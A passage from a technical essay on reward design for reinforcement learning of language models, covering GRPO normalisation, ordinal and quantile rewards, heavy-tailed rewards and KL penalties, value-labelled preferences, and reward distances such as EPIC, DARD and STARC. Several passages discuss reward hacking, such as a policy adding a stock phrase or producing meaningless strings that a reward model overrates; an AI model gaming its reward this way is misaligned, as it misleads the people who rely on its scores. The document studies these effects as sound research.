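One argument for dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation is that it makes training faster. Ge and colleagues prove that, for 0-or-1 rewards, the variance p(1 − p) limits how sharply the slope of a problem's success rate can change. When the variance is small, training can safely take larger steps, and dividing by the small standard deviation enlarges them. Their proof that this speeds up training assumes that learning one problem doesn't interfere with learning another. In experiments on mathematics problems, separate divisors worked better than a shared divisor or none for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but they found no statistically clear difference between the three for a model with 7 billion. Every correct answer in these experiments was worth 1, so they didn't test whether it is safe to discard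 the difference between a gap of 100 and a gap of 0.2.

The division also gives more weight to rare successes. If only one answer in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 1 for each correct answer when half the group is correct. Without the division, these numbers are 0.875 and 0.5. Lambert describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that drops the division because dividing gives more weight to problems that a model almost always or almost never solves. He notes the drawback that a single success on a hard problem may be exactly what the model needs to learn from.

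Agrawal and colleagues argue that standardisation also protects against reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without giving better answers. If a stock phrase adds 5 points to every answer in a group, no answer gains an advantage from it. But when a policy first starts using the phrase, only some of its answers contain it, and those score higher than the others in their group. Standardisation therefore protects against the phrase only once every answer in the group contains it.

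Small gaps between learned rewards may also be mostly noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that when the rewards for a prompt have a small standard deviation, dividing by it amplifies the noise in the updates for that prompt. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results when rewards were noisy and close together, but made little difference on math problems with reliable 0-or-1 rewards.

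Using separate divisors isn't necessarily the cautious choice when we don't trust a reward model's scale across prompts, because it still determines how much each prompt counts. Demir and colleagues observe that GRPO never needs such a scale. But in the example with gaps of 100, 0.2 and 0.2, standardising each prompt separately gives the medical error and each improvement in style equal weight, and nothing in the preference data supports that.

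## Rewards known only by rank

For a group of two answers, GRPO's standardisation keeps only the order of the rewards. Some feedback contains only an order from the start. If a person ranks ten answers from best to worst, we don't learn how much better one answer is than another. A reward that represents only a ranking is on an ordinal scale, so its admissible transformations are the monotone ones, which replace every reward r with f(r) for some increasing function f.

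### What an order is enough for

Suppose three answers to a prompt have rewards of 0, 4 and 10. Taking square roots changes these to 0, 2 and 3.16 but keeps their order. In best-of-n sampling, we sample n answers and keep the one with the highest reward, so we keep the same answer either way. Pairwise accuracy, the share of human comparisons in which a reward model scores the chosen answer higher, doesn't change either. The median answer is still the median, and the same holds for other quantiles. All of this is true for any increasing function, and we could use a different one for each prompt as long as we only compare answers to the same prompt.

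A transformation that preserves the ranking of rewards can still change which option has the higher average. An even gamble between the worst answer, with reward 0, and the best, with reward 10, averages 5, which beats a sure 4. After taking square roots, the gamble averages 1.58 and loses to 2. "The gamble is better than the middle answer" is therefore not a meaningful statement about an ordinal reward. Such a transformation can also change which path has the higher discounted sum of rewards. If we replace the rewards in the two-route example with their cube roots, the short route returns 2 and the long route returns 0.9 × 2.15 = 1.94, so the short route becomes the better one.

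A few comparisons of averages do hold under every increasing function, as in the earlier example of averaged grades. This happens when one policy is at least as likely as the other to exceed any given score. The gamble and the sure answer don't meet this condition, because the gamble is more likely to exceed 5 but less likely to exceed 3.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that knowing a reward up to a monotone transformation is sufficient for optimising a language model's responses. This holds for best-of-n sampling, and for training without a penalty if it always finds the top-scoring answer, but not for training with a KL penalty. With β = 1 and two answers equally likely under the reference policy, squaring rewards of 2 and 1 raises the better answer's probability under the best policy from 73% to 95%. Two reward models with identical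 accuracy can therefore lead to different policies, and a policy can also learn faster from one than from the other.

Some designers deliberately change the spacing between rewards. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the sum of a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward. Before adding them, they doubled negative harmlessness scores and replaced each positive score h with log(1 + h). This keeps the order of the harmlessness scores but can reverse the order of the sums. An answer with 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness originally beats one with 1 and 0.5, by 2 to 1.5, but loses by 0 to 1.41 after the change. Another language model compared the trained model with one trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, it judged the model trained on the changed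 reward better in 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness.

### Choosing policies by ranks and quantiles

Methods for choosing policies without adding up rewards date back at least to 1974, when Mitten proposed one that starts from preferences between policies at each state. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023), which describes Mitten's method, starts instead from a single ranking of probability distributions over whole paths and examines when no ordinary reinforcement learning problem could represent that ranking.

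In 2011, Paul Weng defined a Markov decision process with ordinal rewards. As *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) explains, its rewards come from a qualitative scale, so we can tell which of two is better but not by how much. If steps are graded good, acceptable or bad, we can't add a good step to a bad one. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore records how often each grade follows an action and calculates the action's value from these frequencies.

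Weng's own approach compares policies using a reference point. For example, we could rank policies by how often their results beat those of one fixed policy. Comparing policies directly with each other can produce a cycle. Suppose nine results are numbered from worst to best, and each of three policies produces three of them equally often: the first produces 2, 4 and 9, the second 1, 6 and 8, and the third 3, 5 and 7. Then the first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine. Measuring every policy against the same reference prevents such cycles because it gives each policy a single number.

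Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, rank policies by a quantile of their results. The 25% quantile of the gamble between 0 and 10 is 0, so the sure 4 ranks higher. The 75% quantile is 10, so the gamble ranks higher. Taking square roots of the rewards changes neither ranking. How much risk to accept now depends on the choice of quantile rather than the spacing of the rewards.

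For a task with many steps, this method needs a ranking of complete paths. Gilbert and colleagues then use binary search to find the best achievable quantile. They pick a result and find the policy most likely to do at least that well. This is an ordinary expected-reward problem with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the probability of success is high enough, they try a better result, and otherwise a worse one. Each attempt halves the remaining range, so ten are enough for 1,000 distinguishable results.

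A quantile doesn't depend on how bad the results below it are. In the three-route example, consider a policy that takes the long route 91% of the time and crashes 9% of the time. Its average return is −0.81, but its 10% quantile is 9, so ranking by that quantile puts it above always taking the short route, which returns 8.

An agent that maximizes a quantile of its results, such as the median, may also want to abandon its plan partway through. Suppose a task ends at once with the worst result 40% of the time. Otherwise, the agent chooses between the middle result for certain and a gamble that gives the best result 80% of the time and the worst result 20% of the time. At the start, a plan to gamble has a 52% chance of the worst result, so planning to take the middle result gives a higher median. But once the agent has survived the first step, the gamble's median is the best result, so the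 agent would rather gamble. Gilbert and colleagues have the agent stick to its original plan. Their best policies may also depend on what the agent has collected so far, and in tasks that never end, there may be no optimal policy that follows the same rule at every step.

For language models, *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces each answer's reward with a calibrated reward, which is the share of the base model's answers to the same prompt that it outscores, with ties counting as half. Applying an increasing function to the original reward leaves this number unchanged. Its average over a policy's answers also has a clear meaning, since it equals the policy's win rate against the base model.

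That meaning depends on the base model, though, even when people rank the answers the same way. If the base model gives the answers worth 0, 4 and 10 equally often, their calibrated rewards are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, and the even gamble between the worst and best answers ties with the middle one. If it gives the worst answer 80% of the time and the others 10% each, the gamble averages 0.675 and loses to the middle answer's 0.85. If it gives the best answer 80% of the time and the others 10% each, the gamble averages 0.325 and beats the middle answer's 0.15.

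If ties are negligible, best-of-n sampling multiplies an answer's probability by nCⁿ⁻¹, where C is the answer's calibrated reward. With n = 4, an answer that beats 90% of the base model's answers becomes 2.9 times as likely, while a median answer becomes half as likely. Training on log C under a KL penalty with β = 1/3 has the same best policy as best-of-4, because exp(3 log C) = C³. Training on C or on e¹⁰ᶜ with the same penalty has a different best policy, even though all three rewards rank the answers alike. Calibration removes the original reward's arbitrary spacing, but training still requires choosing a spacing.

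Balashankar and colleagues choose the transformation of C according to how people will use the model. They estimated C from 100 sampled answers per prompt, which puts the estimate within about 0.14 of the true value with 95% probability. Using e¹⁰ᶜ improved best-of-4 win rates over the best existing method by up to 3% for helpfulness and 8% for summaries. A larger reward model judged these wins, and it agreed with human preferences in about 77% of cases. Win rates count a narrow win as much as a wide one, so we can't tell from these results whether the method gives up large improvements for a greater number of small ones.

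### How an order-preserving change can defeat a KL penalty

Under a KL penalty, the highest rewards can matter a great deal even if very rare. A distribution of rewards is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if the base policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

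Suppose the base policy's answer scores above x with probability e^(−2x), so the scores aren't heavy-tailed. Replacing each score x with eˣ keeps the answers in the same order, but the probability of a new score above y is 1/y², which is heavy-tailed. The table shows two policies that make very high scores more common and otherwise behave like the base policy.

| New scores made more common | Chance before | Chance after | Rise in average new score | Rise in average original score | KL divergence |
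|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| above 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00014 | 0.00015 |

The second policy is just as good as the first under the new scores, and its penalty is about one five-hundredth as large. We can repeat this with ever rarer answers, so the penalised objective has no upper limit, however large β is. Under the original scores, the gain shrinks along with the penalty.

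If the very high scores are correct, these policies occasionally give an excellent answer and otherwise answer as the base model would. If the scores are errors in the reward model, the policies may be no better than the base model, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that weakening the penalty can make the policy's true value as high as we like, provided that true value has no upper limit and the errors are independent of it and not heavy-tailed. They concede that real errors probably aren't independent.

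Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. The larger model's scores on 16,000 short texts generated by a language model were roughly normally distributed. A search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 1.9 above the average, but it was so unlikely under the base model that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the base model and raise the average score by only 0.019.

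Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, made a reward heavy-tailed by raising the absolute value of each score to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. With the eighth power, scores of 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 256 and 6,561. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model using GRPO and a KL penalty with β = 1, and judged its answers with a stronger reward model not used in training.

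With the higher powers, the training reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, but the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. The original and transformed rewards rank all answers identically, so no test of pairwise accuracy could have predicted the difference.

The experiment doesn't establish that the heavy tail caused the collapse. Raising scores to a high power also widens the gaps between all scores above 1, which has much the same effect as lowering β. Dividing by each group's standard deviation, as GRPO usually does, would remove this effect, but it would also limit the influence of extreme scores. With four answers per group, as in this experiment, no answer could have an advantage above 1.73. Also, Zhang and colleagues' clearest measurements of the tails reflect extremely low scores, whereas Kwa and colleagues' argument depends on extremely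 high ones.

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes making rare answers much more common more heavily than KL does. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 4.6 for both policies in the table, so moving to rarer answers no longer makes the penalty smaller. With this penalty, the stronger model's score rose and levelled off in their experiments. But Rényi divergence of any order above 1 is at least as large as KL divergence, and they kept β at 1, so part of the improvement may come from a larger penalty.

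Heavy tails can also arise without transforming the reward. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to search for meaningless strings that a reward model scores highly. Under a KL penalty, the scores of the strings it found had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a second reward model's score eventually fell as the first model's score rose. Ordinary samples, like Kwa and colleagues', might not contain any such strings.

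The calibrated reward can't exceed 1, so using it in training would prevent the problem in the table. Best-of-n sampling would choose the same answers before and after the change from x to eˣ. Neither method protects against a reward model that ranks bad answers highest. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward's errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, then the gain in true value from selecting only answers with rewards above a threshold approaches zero as the threshold rises.

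### Why rankings within prompts can't identify the best model

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the most preferred language model from rankings of answers to the same prompt, however many rankings it has. The proof needs only two models and two prompts:

1. The models differ only on these prompts. The first model gives the better answer to one prompt, and the second model gives the better answer to the other.
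2. Two people agree about which answer to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more. One therefore prefers the first model, and the other prefers the second.
3. Both people supply the same rankings, so the algorithm chooses the same model for both. For one of them, it is the wrong model.

Rankings within prompts stay the same if we apply a different increasing function to the rewards on each prompt. We can therefore shrink the gap on one prompt and stretch it on another until whichever model we choose scores higher overall, as in the earlier example with the medical prompt.

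The proof depends on having to choose between the two models. If a third model gave the better answer to both prompts, the rankings would be enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum looked for signs of such trade-offs while training a model with DPO. They tracked 100 held-out comparisons. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. This suggests that training improves some answers at the expense of others, though the loss can also rise when the preferred answer is still ahead but by a smaller margin.

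Whitfill and Slocum apply their theorem to all methods that learn from choices between pairs of answers, including DPO and training with a Bradley–Terry reward model. But they assume in their proof that each comparison shows only which answer is better. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that if people choose as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, the log-odds of their choices equal the difference in reward. The two people in the proof would then make mistakes at different rates. The theorem therefore applies to Bradley–Terry training only if choice frequencies do not measure what people care about.

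### Whether choice frequencies measure importance

Whitfill and Slocum argue that preference comparisons fail to show how much an improvement matters. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with one, and accurate health information to dangerously wrong medical advice. If both choices are close to unanimous, the Bradley–Terry formula gives them similar gaps in reward, although correcting the medical advice matters far more.

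A small difference in how often people make mistakes could still change the formula's result. If people chose the correct spelling 99.9% of the time and the safe advice 99.99% of the time, the gaps would be 6.9 and 9.2. But measuring such rates would take tens of thousands of comparisons, and the second gap would still be only a third larger than the first.

I think a less obvious medical error makes the argument stronger. Suppose only 60% of labelers notice that a recommended dose is dangerous, while 99% notice a misspelled word. The reward gaps are then 0.4 for the dose and 4.6 for the spelling, so a policy trained on this reward would accept the dangerous dose to avoid the misspelling. The choice frequencies measure how easily people can tell which answer is better, not how much better it is.

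A defender of the formula can reply that people's judgments of an answer vary from one occasion to the next, and that this variation is less likely to hide a large difference in value than a small one. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes explicit the assumption this requires. It treats the quality of each answer as random and shows that the Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every answer's quality follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, with the same fixed shape but its own centre. Judgments must therefore vary as much for spelling as for medicine. If medical errors are harder to judge than spelling errors, the amount of variation differs and we can't compare the two gaps.

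This objection is weaker when the comparisons are similar. If people find two pairs of summaries equally easy to judge, the pair with the more lopsided choices probably differs more in quality.

Whitfill and Slocum also point out that most datasets compare any two answers only once, and they conclude that we can't recover how often people would choose each one. This is too strong, since a reward model can generalize across similar pairs. If people prefer the more complete answer in 88% of similar pairs, the model can learn a reward gap of about 2 without seeing any pair twice. But the gap then depends on which pairs the model treats as similar.

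Another of their arguments is mistaken because the Bradley–Terry formula assumes a logistic distribution for the noise in a single comparison, not for the sizes of the improvements in a dataset. They asked people to put a value on improvements, found that the values were more tightly clustered than a logistic distribution, and took this as evidence against the formula.

### Asking people what an improvement is worth

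If choice frequencies don't measure importance, we can ask people directly. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) describes a version of the Bradley–Terry model that accepts graded comparisons, typically between −1 and 1, instead of only wins and losses. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* adds labels of good, normal and bad, so that scores reflect quality as well as relative preference. These three labels can separate a dangerous answer from a clumsy one, but they don't determine how many clumsy answers are as bad as one dangerous answer.

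Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five labelers to state the most they would pay to get the better of two answers rather than the worse one, using prompts from two public collections. The labelers made over 25,000 judgments, which took about 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. The researchers then trained models with a version of DPO that makes the gap between two answers' rewards match the stated amount, instead of only making the chosen answer score higher.

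The stated amounts contained information that a model could learn. On new comparisons, a model trained on amounts predicted the stated amounts with a mean squared error 56% lower than a model trained on choices. Only the first model had been trained to predict amounts, so the result doesn't show that amounts are a better measure of importance than choices.

Their most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeler could compare the models as a whole. Labelers judged the answers to each prompt, both by choosing between them and by stating an amount, and then said which model they preferred. The table shows how often each method favoured a model that the labeler liked at least as much as the other.

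| Cases | Trained on stated amounts | Trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| All 401 | 90.27% | 83.29% |
| The 48 in which the methods disagreed | 91.67% | 33.33% |

The methods agreed in 353 of the 401 cases, so knowing the amounts usually made no difference. In the other 48, the amounts led to an acceptable model 44 times and the choices 16 times. The labeler apparently liked both models equally in 12 of these cases, which count for both methods. Without those ties, the amounts were right 32 times and the choices 4 times.

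This is good evidence that people's overall preferences reflect how much they care about each prompt. But each labeler supplied both the amounts and the overall preference, so a labeler who just added up their own three amounts would make the method look perfect. Whitfill and Slocum also say they piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one with promising results, which may make the difference look larger than it is.

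In a second experiment, an existing reward model judged the answers instead of people. One language model learned from the exact gaps between the reward model's scores, and another learned only from which answer scored higher. The first reached a 50% higher average reward and had improved more after 2,000 training steps than the second had after 14,000. The comparison favoured the gaps because they contained no human error and because the choices contained none of the mistakes from which Bradley–Terry training could have inferred the size of a gap.

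The third experiment trained models on the human data. The table compares them by how often they ranked the preferred answer higher on new data and by their win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark.

| Measure | Trained on stated amounts | Trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 51.6% | 51.1% |
| Weighted by stated amount | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.0% | 46.0% |
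| Differences of substance | 47.2% | 44.8% |
| Differences of style | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 5.9% | 3.8% |

The results fit the argument, since training on amounts improved results on important comparisons and made them worse on style. But neither model had learned much about which answers people prefer, since guessing would be right half the time, and on differences of substance both did worse than guessing. Whitfill and Slocum describe the Arena-Hard result as almost 55% more wins, but both models lost at least 94% of the time. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because Whitfill and Slocum give no margin of error for any of these figures and the results changed with the KL penalty. With a weaker penalty, the advantage of training on amounts was much larger (65% against 50% on all comparisons), and with a stronger one both models fell to 34%.

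Measuring reward in money assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person whatever else they have, which is reasonable for small sums. Assuming that a dollar is worth the same to different people is harder to justify, because a richer labeler may offer more for the same improvement. The reward is also supposed to represent the preferences of the model's developer, but the amounts come from labelers who earned about $15 an hour. A healthy labeler may offer little to correct medical advice that could harm someone else.

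The labelers never paid the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite research finding that stated and paid amounts usually don't differ much. If everyone exaggerated all amounts by the same factor, the reward would only be multiplied by a constant, and the ranking of models would stay the same. But the ranking could change if people exaggerated more for dramatic errors than for dull ones.

Labelers may also use the scale differently, and some gave amounts relative to a reference improvement instead of in dollars. Standardising each labeler's amounts separately reduces these differences but, as noted earlier, can also change how much some prompts count. In a separate check, labelers who judged the same comparisons agreed only about 67% of the time, and one mistaken judgment with a large amount can outweigh many correct ones with small amounts. The dataset may also contain other errors.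 In the paper's example of a highly valued improvement, the worse answer is just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message.

Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future work use choices between lotteries, which would avoid the use of money. With gaps of 0.2 and 100, someone would be indifferent between a small improvement in style for certain and a 1 in 500 chance of correcting the medical error. People find such small probabilities hard to judge, so we might need improvements of intermediate importance to connect the two. But people would still only have to make simple choices, and together these would determine how much the prompts matter relative to each other, which rankings within prompts can't do.

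## How distances between rewards are built

Suppose we train one reward on choices between lotteries and another on ordinary pairwise choices, and want to know how far apart they are. As we saw at the start, Euclidean distance measures this poorly. A useful distance has to ignore some differences between their values, so we have to decide which ones before building it.

### Why the distance must sometimes be zero

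The usual choice is a pseudometric, a function d with three properties:

- d(R, R) = 0
- d(R₁, R₂) = d(R₂, R₁)
- d(R₁, R₃) ≤ d(R₁, R₂) + d(R₂, R₃) (the triangle inequality)

A metric must also give any two different objects a positive distance. Skalse drops this requirement because we may want to treat different rewards as equivalent. In the two-route example, rewards of 8, 0 and 10 rank all policies the same way as their shaped version, 3, 13 and −10. If we only want to rank policies, the distance between these two sets of rewards should be 0.

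Gleave and colleagues describe a practical use of the triangle inequality. Suppose evaluating a benchmark's true reward takes a lot of resources. We can use those resources once, to build a stand-in that is easier to evaluate and within 0.05 of the true reward. If a learned reward is then 0.10 from the stand-in, it is at most 0.15 from the true reward.

If scaling makes no difference, the smallest Euclidean distance between any reward equivalent to R₁ and any reward equivalent to R₂ is always 0, because we can multiply both rewards by tiny numbers until they are almost zero everywhere. Gleave and colleagues instead tried searching only the rewards equivalent to one of the two and rescaling the result. With this method, the distance from R₁ to R₂ may differ from the distance from R₂ to R₁, and the search is slow and inexact.

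Another way to compare two rewards is to correlate the returns they give to the same episodes. If episodes can start in two different states, we can shape both rewards with a huge potential at one of those states. Both returns then depend almost entirely on where the episode starts, so the rewards look nearly identical, however different they were before shaping.

The more successful distances replace each reward with one standard member of its class. They follow a common recipe:

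1. Canonicalise: remove shaping, and perhaps successor redistribution.
2. Normalise: divide by the overall size of what remains, which removes any positive multiplier.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

Utilities for lotteries give a simple example. Suppose one person's utilities for three outcomes are 0, 4 and 10, and another's are 3, 11 and 23. Subtracting each person's utility for the first outcome leaves the first list unchanged and turns the second into 0, 8 and 20. Dividing each list by its Euclidean length then gives 0, 0.37 and 0.93 for both, so the distance between them is 0, as it should be for two people with the same preferences. Canonicalising a reward for a task with many steps is harder, because shaping can change the reward by a different amount at each step.

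### EPIC: removing shaping without the dynamics

Gleave and colleagues call their distance EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It replaces each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently from the same distribution, and A is a random action. To see what the formula does, let m(s) be the average reward for going from s to a random state by a random action, and let m̄ be the average of m(s) over all states. The canonical reward is then

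R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄.

This is the original reward shaped with m as the potential, minus a constant. Shaping R with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for the step. It also changes m(s) by −Φ(s) and m(s′) by −Φ(s′), plus the same constant for every state. The terms γm(s′) and −m(s) therefore cancel the shaping, and the last term cancels what remains of the constants.

We can try this on the two-route example by letting the reward depend only on the two states and setting it to 0 for every impossible step. If the distribution over A, B and the end is uniform, m is 8/3 at A, 10/3 at B and 0 at the end, and m̄ is 2. With γ = 0.9, the canonical rewards are:

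- short route: 8 + 0 − 2.67 − 1.8 = 3.53
- A to B: 0 + 3 − 2.67 − 1.8 = −1.47
- B to the end: 10 + 0 − 3.33 − 1.8 = 4.87

The shaped rewards of 3, 13 and −10 lead to the same three numbers, provided we shape the impossible steps too.

EPIC then takes the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards,

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is their correlation over a sample of steps. The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. Correlation ignores positive multipliers and added constants, so EPIC doesn't need a separate normalising step. Skalse and colleagues prove that the result is half the Euclidean distance between the canonical rewards after dividing each by its length, with lengths and distances weighted by how likely each step is. This holds if the same distributions are used for canonicalising and for measuring the correlation.

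EPIC therefore needs a distribution over states and one over actions for the formula, and a "coverage distribution" over steps for the correlation. In experiments, Gleave and colleagues usually took all three from the behaviour of some policy, such as one that acts at random. Any choice of distributions removes shaping, but the choice affects the size of nonzero distances. If the distributions leave out a state, its rewards can't affect the distance, so Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible steps.

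To estimate EPIC, we sample a batch of steps on which to compare the rewards and a second batch of states and actions to average over. With 32,768 samples in each batch, this takes about a billion evaluations of a reward. On a simple task in which an agent moves along a line, 25 comparisons took 17 seconds with 4,096 samples in each batch.

### DARD: avoiding impossible steps

EPIC's averages include moves between any two states, even impossible ones such as going from B back to A in the two-route example. Gleave and colleagues include these on purpose, since they may become possible in a new environment. But a learned reward has had no training on them. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room, for which a learned reward is likely to be arbitrarily wrong.

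Such errors can dominate the distance. If we change the reward for the impossible step from B to A from 0 to 20, every policy still gets the same rewards. But the EPIC distance between the old and new rewards, measured over the three possible steps, is 0.94 out of a maximum of 1. Wulfe and colleagues tested a reward that was correct, apart from shaping, on possible steps and random on impossible ones. In one environment, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64.

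Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, uses a model of the environment to choose which steps to average over:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Now S′ is a state reached from s by a random action, and S″ is a state reached from s′ by a random action. DARD also ends by taking the Pearson distance. If we don't already have a model of the environment, we can learn one from data.

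For the step from A to B, the original reward is 0. The next step gives 10, so the second term is 9. The two moves from A average 4, which we subtract. In the last term, S′ is equally likely to be B or the end, and S″ is the end, so the average reward is 5 and we subtract 4.5. The total is 0 + 9 − 4 − 4.5 = 0.5. The same calculation gives −0.5 for the short route and 0 for the last step of the long one. The step from B to A doesn't appear in any of these calculations, so its reward can't affect the results.

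DARD can use rewards for impossible steps, because S″ follows from s′ and not from S′. For example, suppose a robot on a line moves one cell left or right at each step. For a move from cell 0 to cell 1, S′ can be −1 and S″ can be 2, so DARD uses the reward for a leap of three cells. Wulfe and colleagues accept this, arguing that these steps are at least close to possible ones.

Skalse and colleagues also object that DARD's canonical reward isn't generally a shaped version of the original, because the last term depends on s and s′ jointly. The canonical reward might therefore rank policies differently from the original, and canonicalising it again might change it further. DARD still gives two rewards that differ by shaping the same canonical reward, but nobody has shown that it does so only for such rewards.

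DARD also works poorly when neighbouring steps have almost the same reward, for example when a robot takes many tiny steps and its reward is its closeness to a goal. Subtracting the average of the neighbouring rewards then leaves mostly the errors in the learned reward.

### STARC: removing successor redistribution as well

EPIC and DARD both count successor redistribution as a difference between rewards, although it never changes an expected return in the environment where it was made. Skalse and colleagues remove this difference, as well as shaping, in their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics. They require the canonicalising function c to be linear and to change a reward only by shaping and successor redistribution. Two rewards must also have the same canonical form exactly when they differ only by these changes.

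A simple function that qualifies is Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL. We choose any policy π and calculate its value V(s), the expected return from each state s under the reward we are canonicalising. The canonical reward is then

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where the average is over the next states S′ that action a actually leads to from s. Averaging removes redistribution, and V acts as a potential that removes shaping. If someone has shaped R with Φ, then V(s) has fallen by Φ(s), so the shaping cancels. The result is the same for every s′, including impossible ones, so we only need one number for each action in each state.

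In the two-route example, suppose π chooses each route half the time. The value at B is 10, and the value at A is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5. The canonical reward is 8 − 8.5 = −0.5 for the short route and 0 − 8.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 0.5 for the step from A to B. It is always 0 for the last step of the long route, because that step's reward equals the value at B. The table repeats the calculation for a shaped version of the reward and for the original with 2 subtracted from every step.

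| Reward | Short route | A to B | B to end | Value at A | Value at B | Canonical short route | Canonical A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8.5 | 10 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shaped with 5 at A and 20 at B | 3 | 13 | −10 | 3.5 | −10 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Original minus 2 per step | 6 | −2 | 8 | 5.6 | 8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The original and shaped rewards have the same canonical form, so their distance is 0. To compare the original with the reward in the last row, we divide each canonical form by its Euclidean length. This turns −0.5 and 0.5 into −0.71 and 0.71, and 0.4 and −0.4 into 0.71 and −0.71. The two results are opposites, so the Euclidean distance between them is 2, the maximum for vectors of length 1. That fits the earlier finding that subtracting 2 from every step makes the short route better than the long one.

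After normalising, a tiny lead counts as much as a large one. Subtracting 1.10 from every step leaves the long route ahead by 0.01, and the distance from the original is 0. Subtracting 1.12 puts the short route ahead by 0.008, and the distance is 2. Except at an exact tie, the distance can only be 0 or 2, because policies in this example can differ only in how often they take the long route.

The same change can matter much less when there are more options. If we add the crash with its reward of −100 and let π choose each of the three routes a third of the time, subtracting 2 from every step moves the reward a distance of only 0.014. The change still makes the short route score higher than the long one, but under both rewards, avoiding the crash matters far more than choosing between those two routes.

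We could have chosen a π that always takes the long route, which would give canonical rewards of −1 and 0 instead of −0.5 and 0.5. We could also have canonicalised by choosing the equivalent reward with the smallest Euclidean length, or normalised by the gap between the best and worst returns. These choices change the sizes of distances, but not which pairs of rewards are at distance 0.

In the earlier example with 400 rewards, canonicalising leaves 30 dimensions. Normalising then keeps only the direction, which removes one more dimension and leaves the 29 that the ranking of policies determines.

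If a language model's whole answer counts as one action, V is the average score of π's answers to the prompt. VAL subtracts this average from each answer's score, just as GRPO subtracts the average score of a group of answers. STARC then divides the scores for all prompts by the same number, so unlike GRPO it preserves the relative importance of prompts.

### When the data contain few of the possible steps

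VAL needs to be able to sample next states, but it doesn't need a model of the environment. It also needs a value function for every reward we compare. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that calculating one can take about as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid. They're right about the computation, but VAL only has to evaluate a fixed policy, so a failed search for a good policy can't distort the result.

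Nyanhongo and colleagues mainly study cases where we have rewards for only a limited sample of steps. A 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of cells, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can take fewer than 400 different steps. EPIC's sample estimate adds up the available rewards but divides by the total number of steps in the formula, so missing steps count as zeros.

EPIC should give a step the same canonical reward however the reward is shaped, but it can fail to do so when steps are missing. One example has eight states and a reward of 1 for every step, shaped with random potentials 1,000 times. When no steps are missing, a particular step gets the same canonical reward each time. With about a third of the steps missing, the standard deviation of its canonical reward is 2.84, and with 77% missing, it is 7.36.

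Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, SRRD, uses more averages:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

The six sets of states come from the steps in the sample:

- S₁ contains the states that follow s′, and S₂ the non-terminal states that follow s.
- S₃ contains the starting states of all sampled steps, and S₄ the states that follow them.
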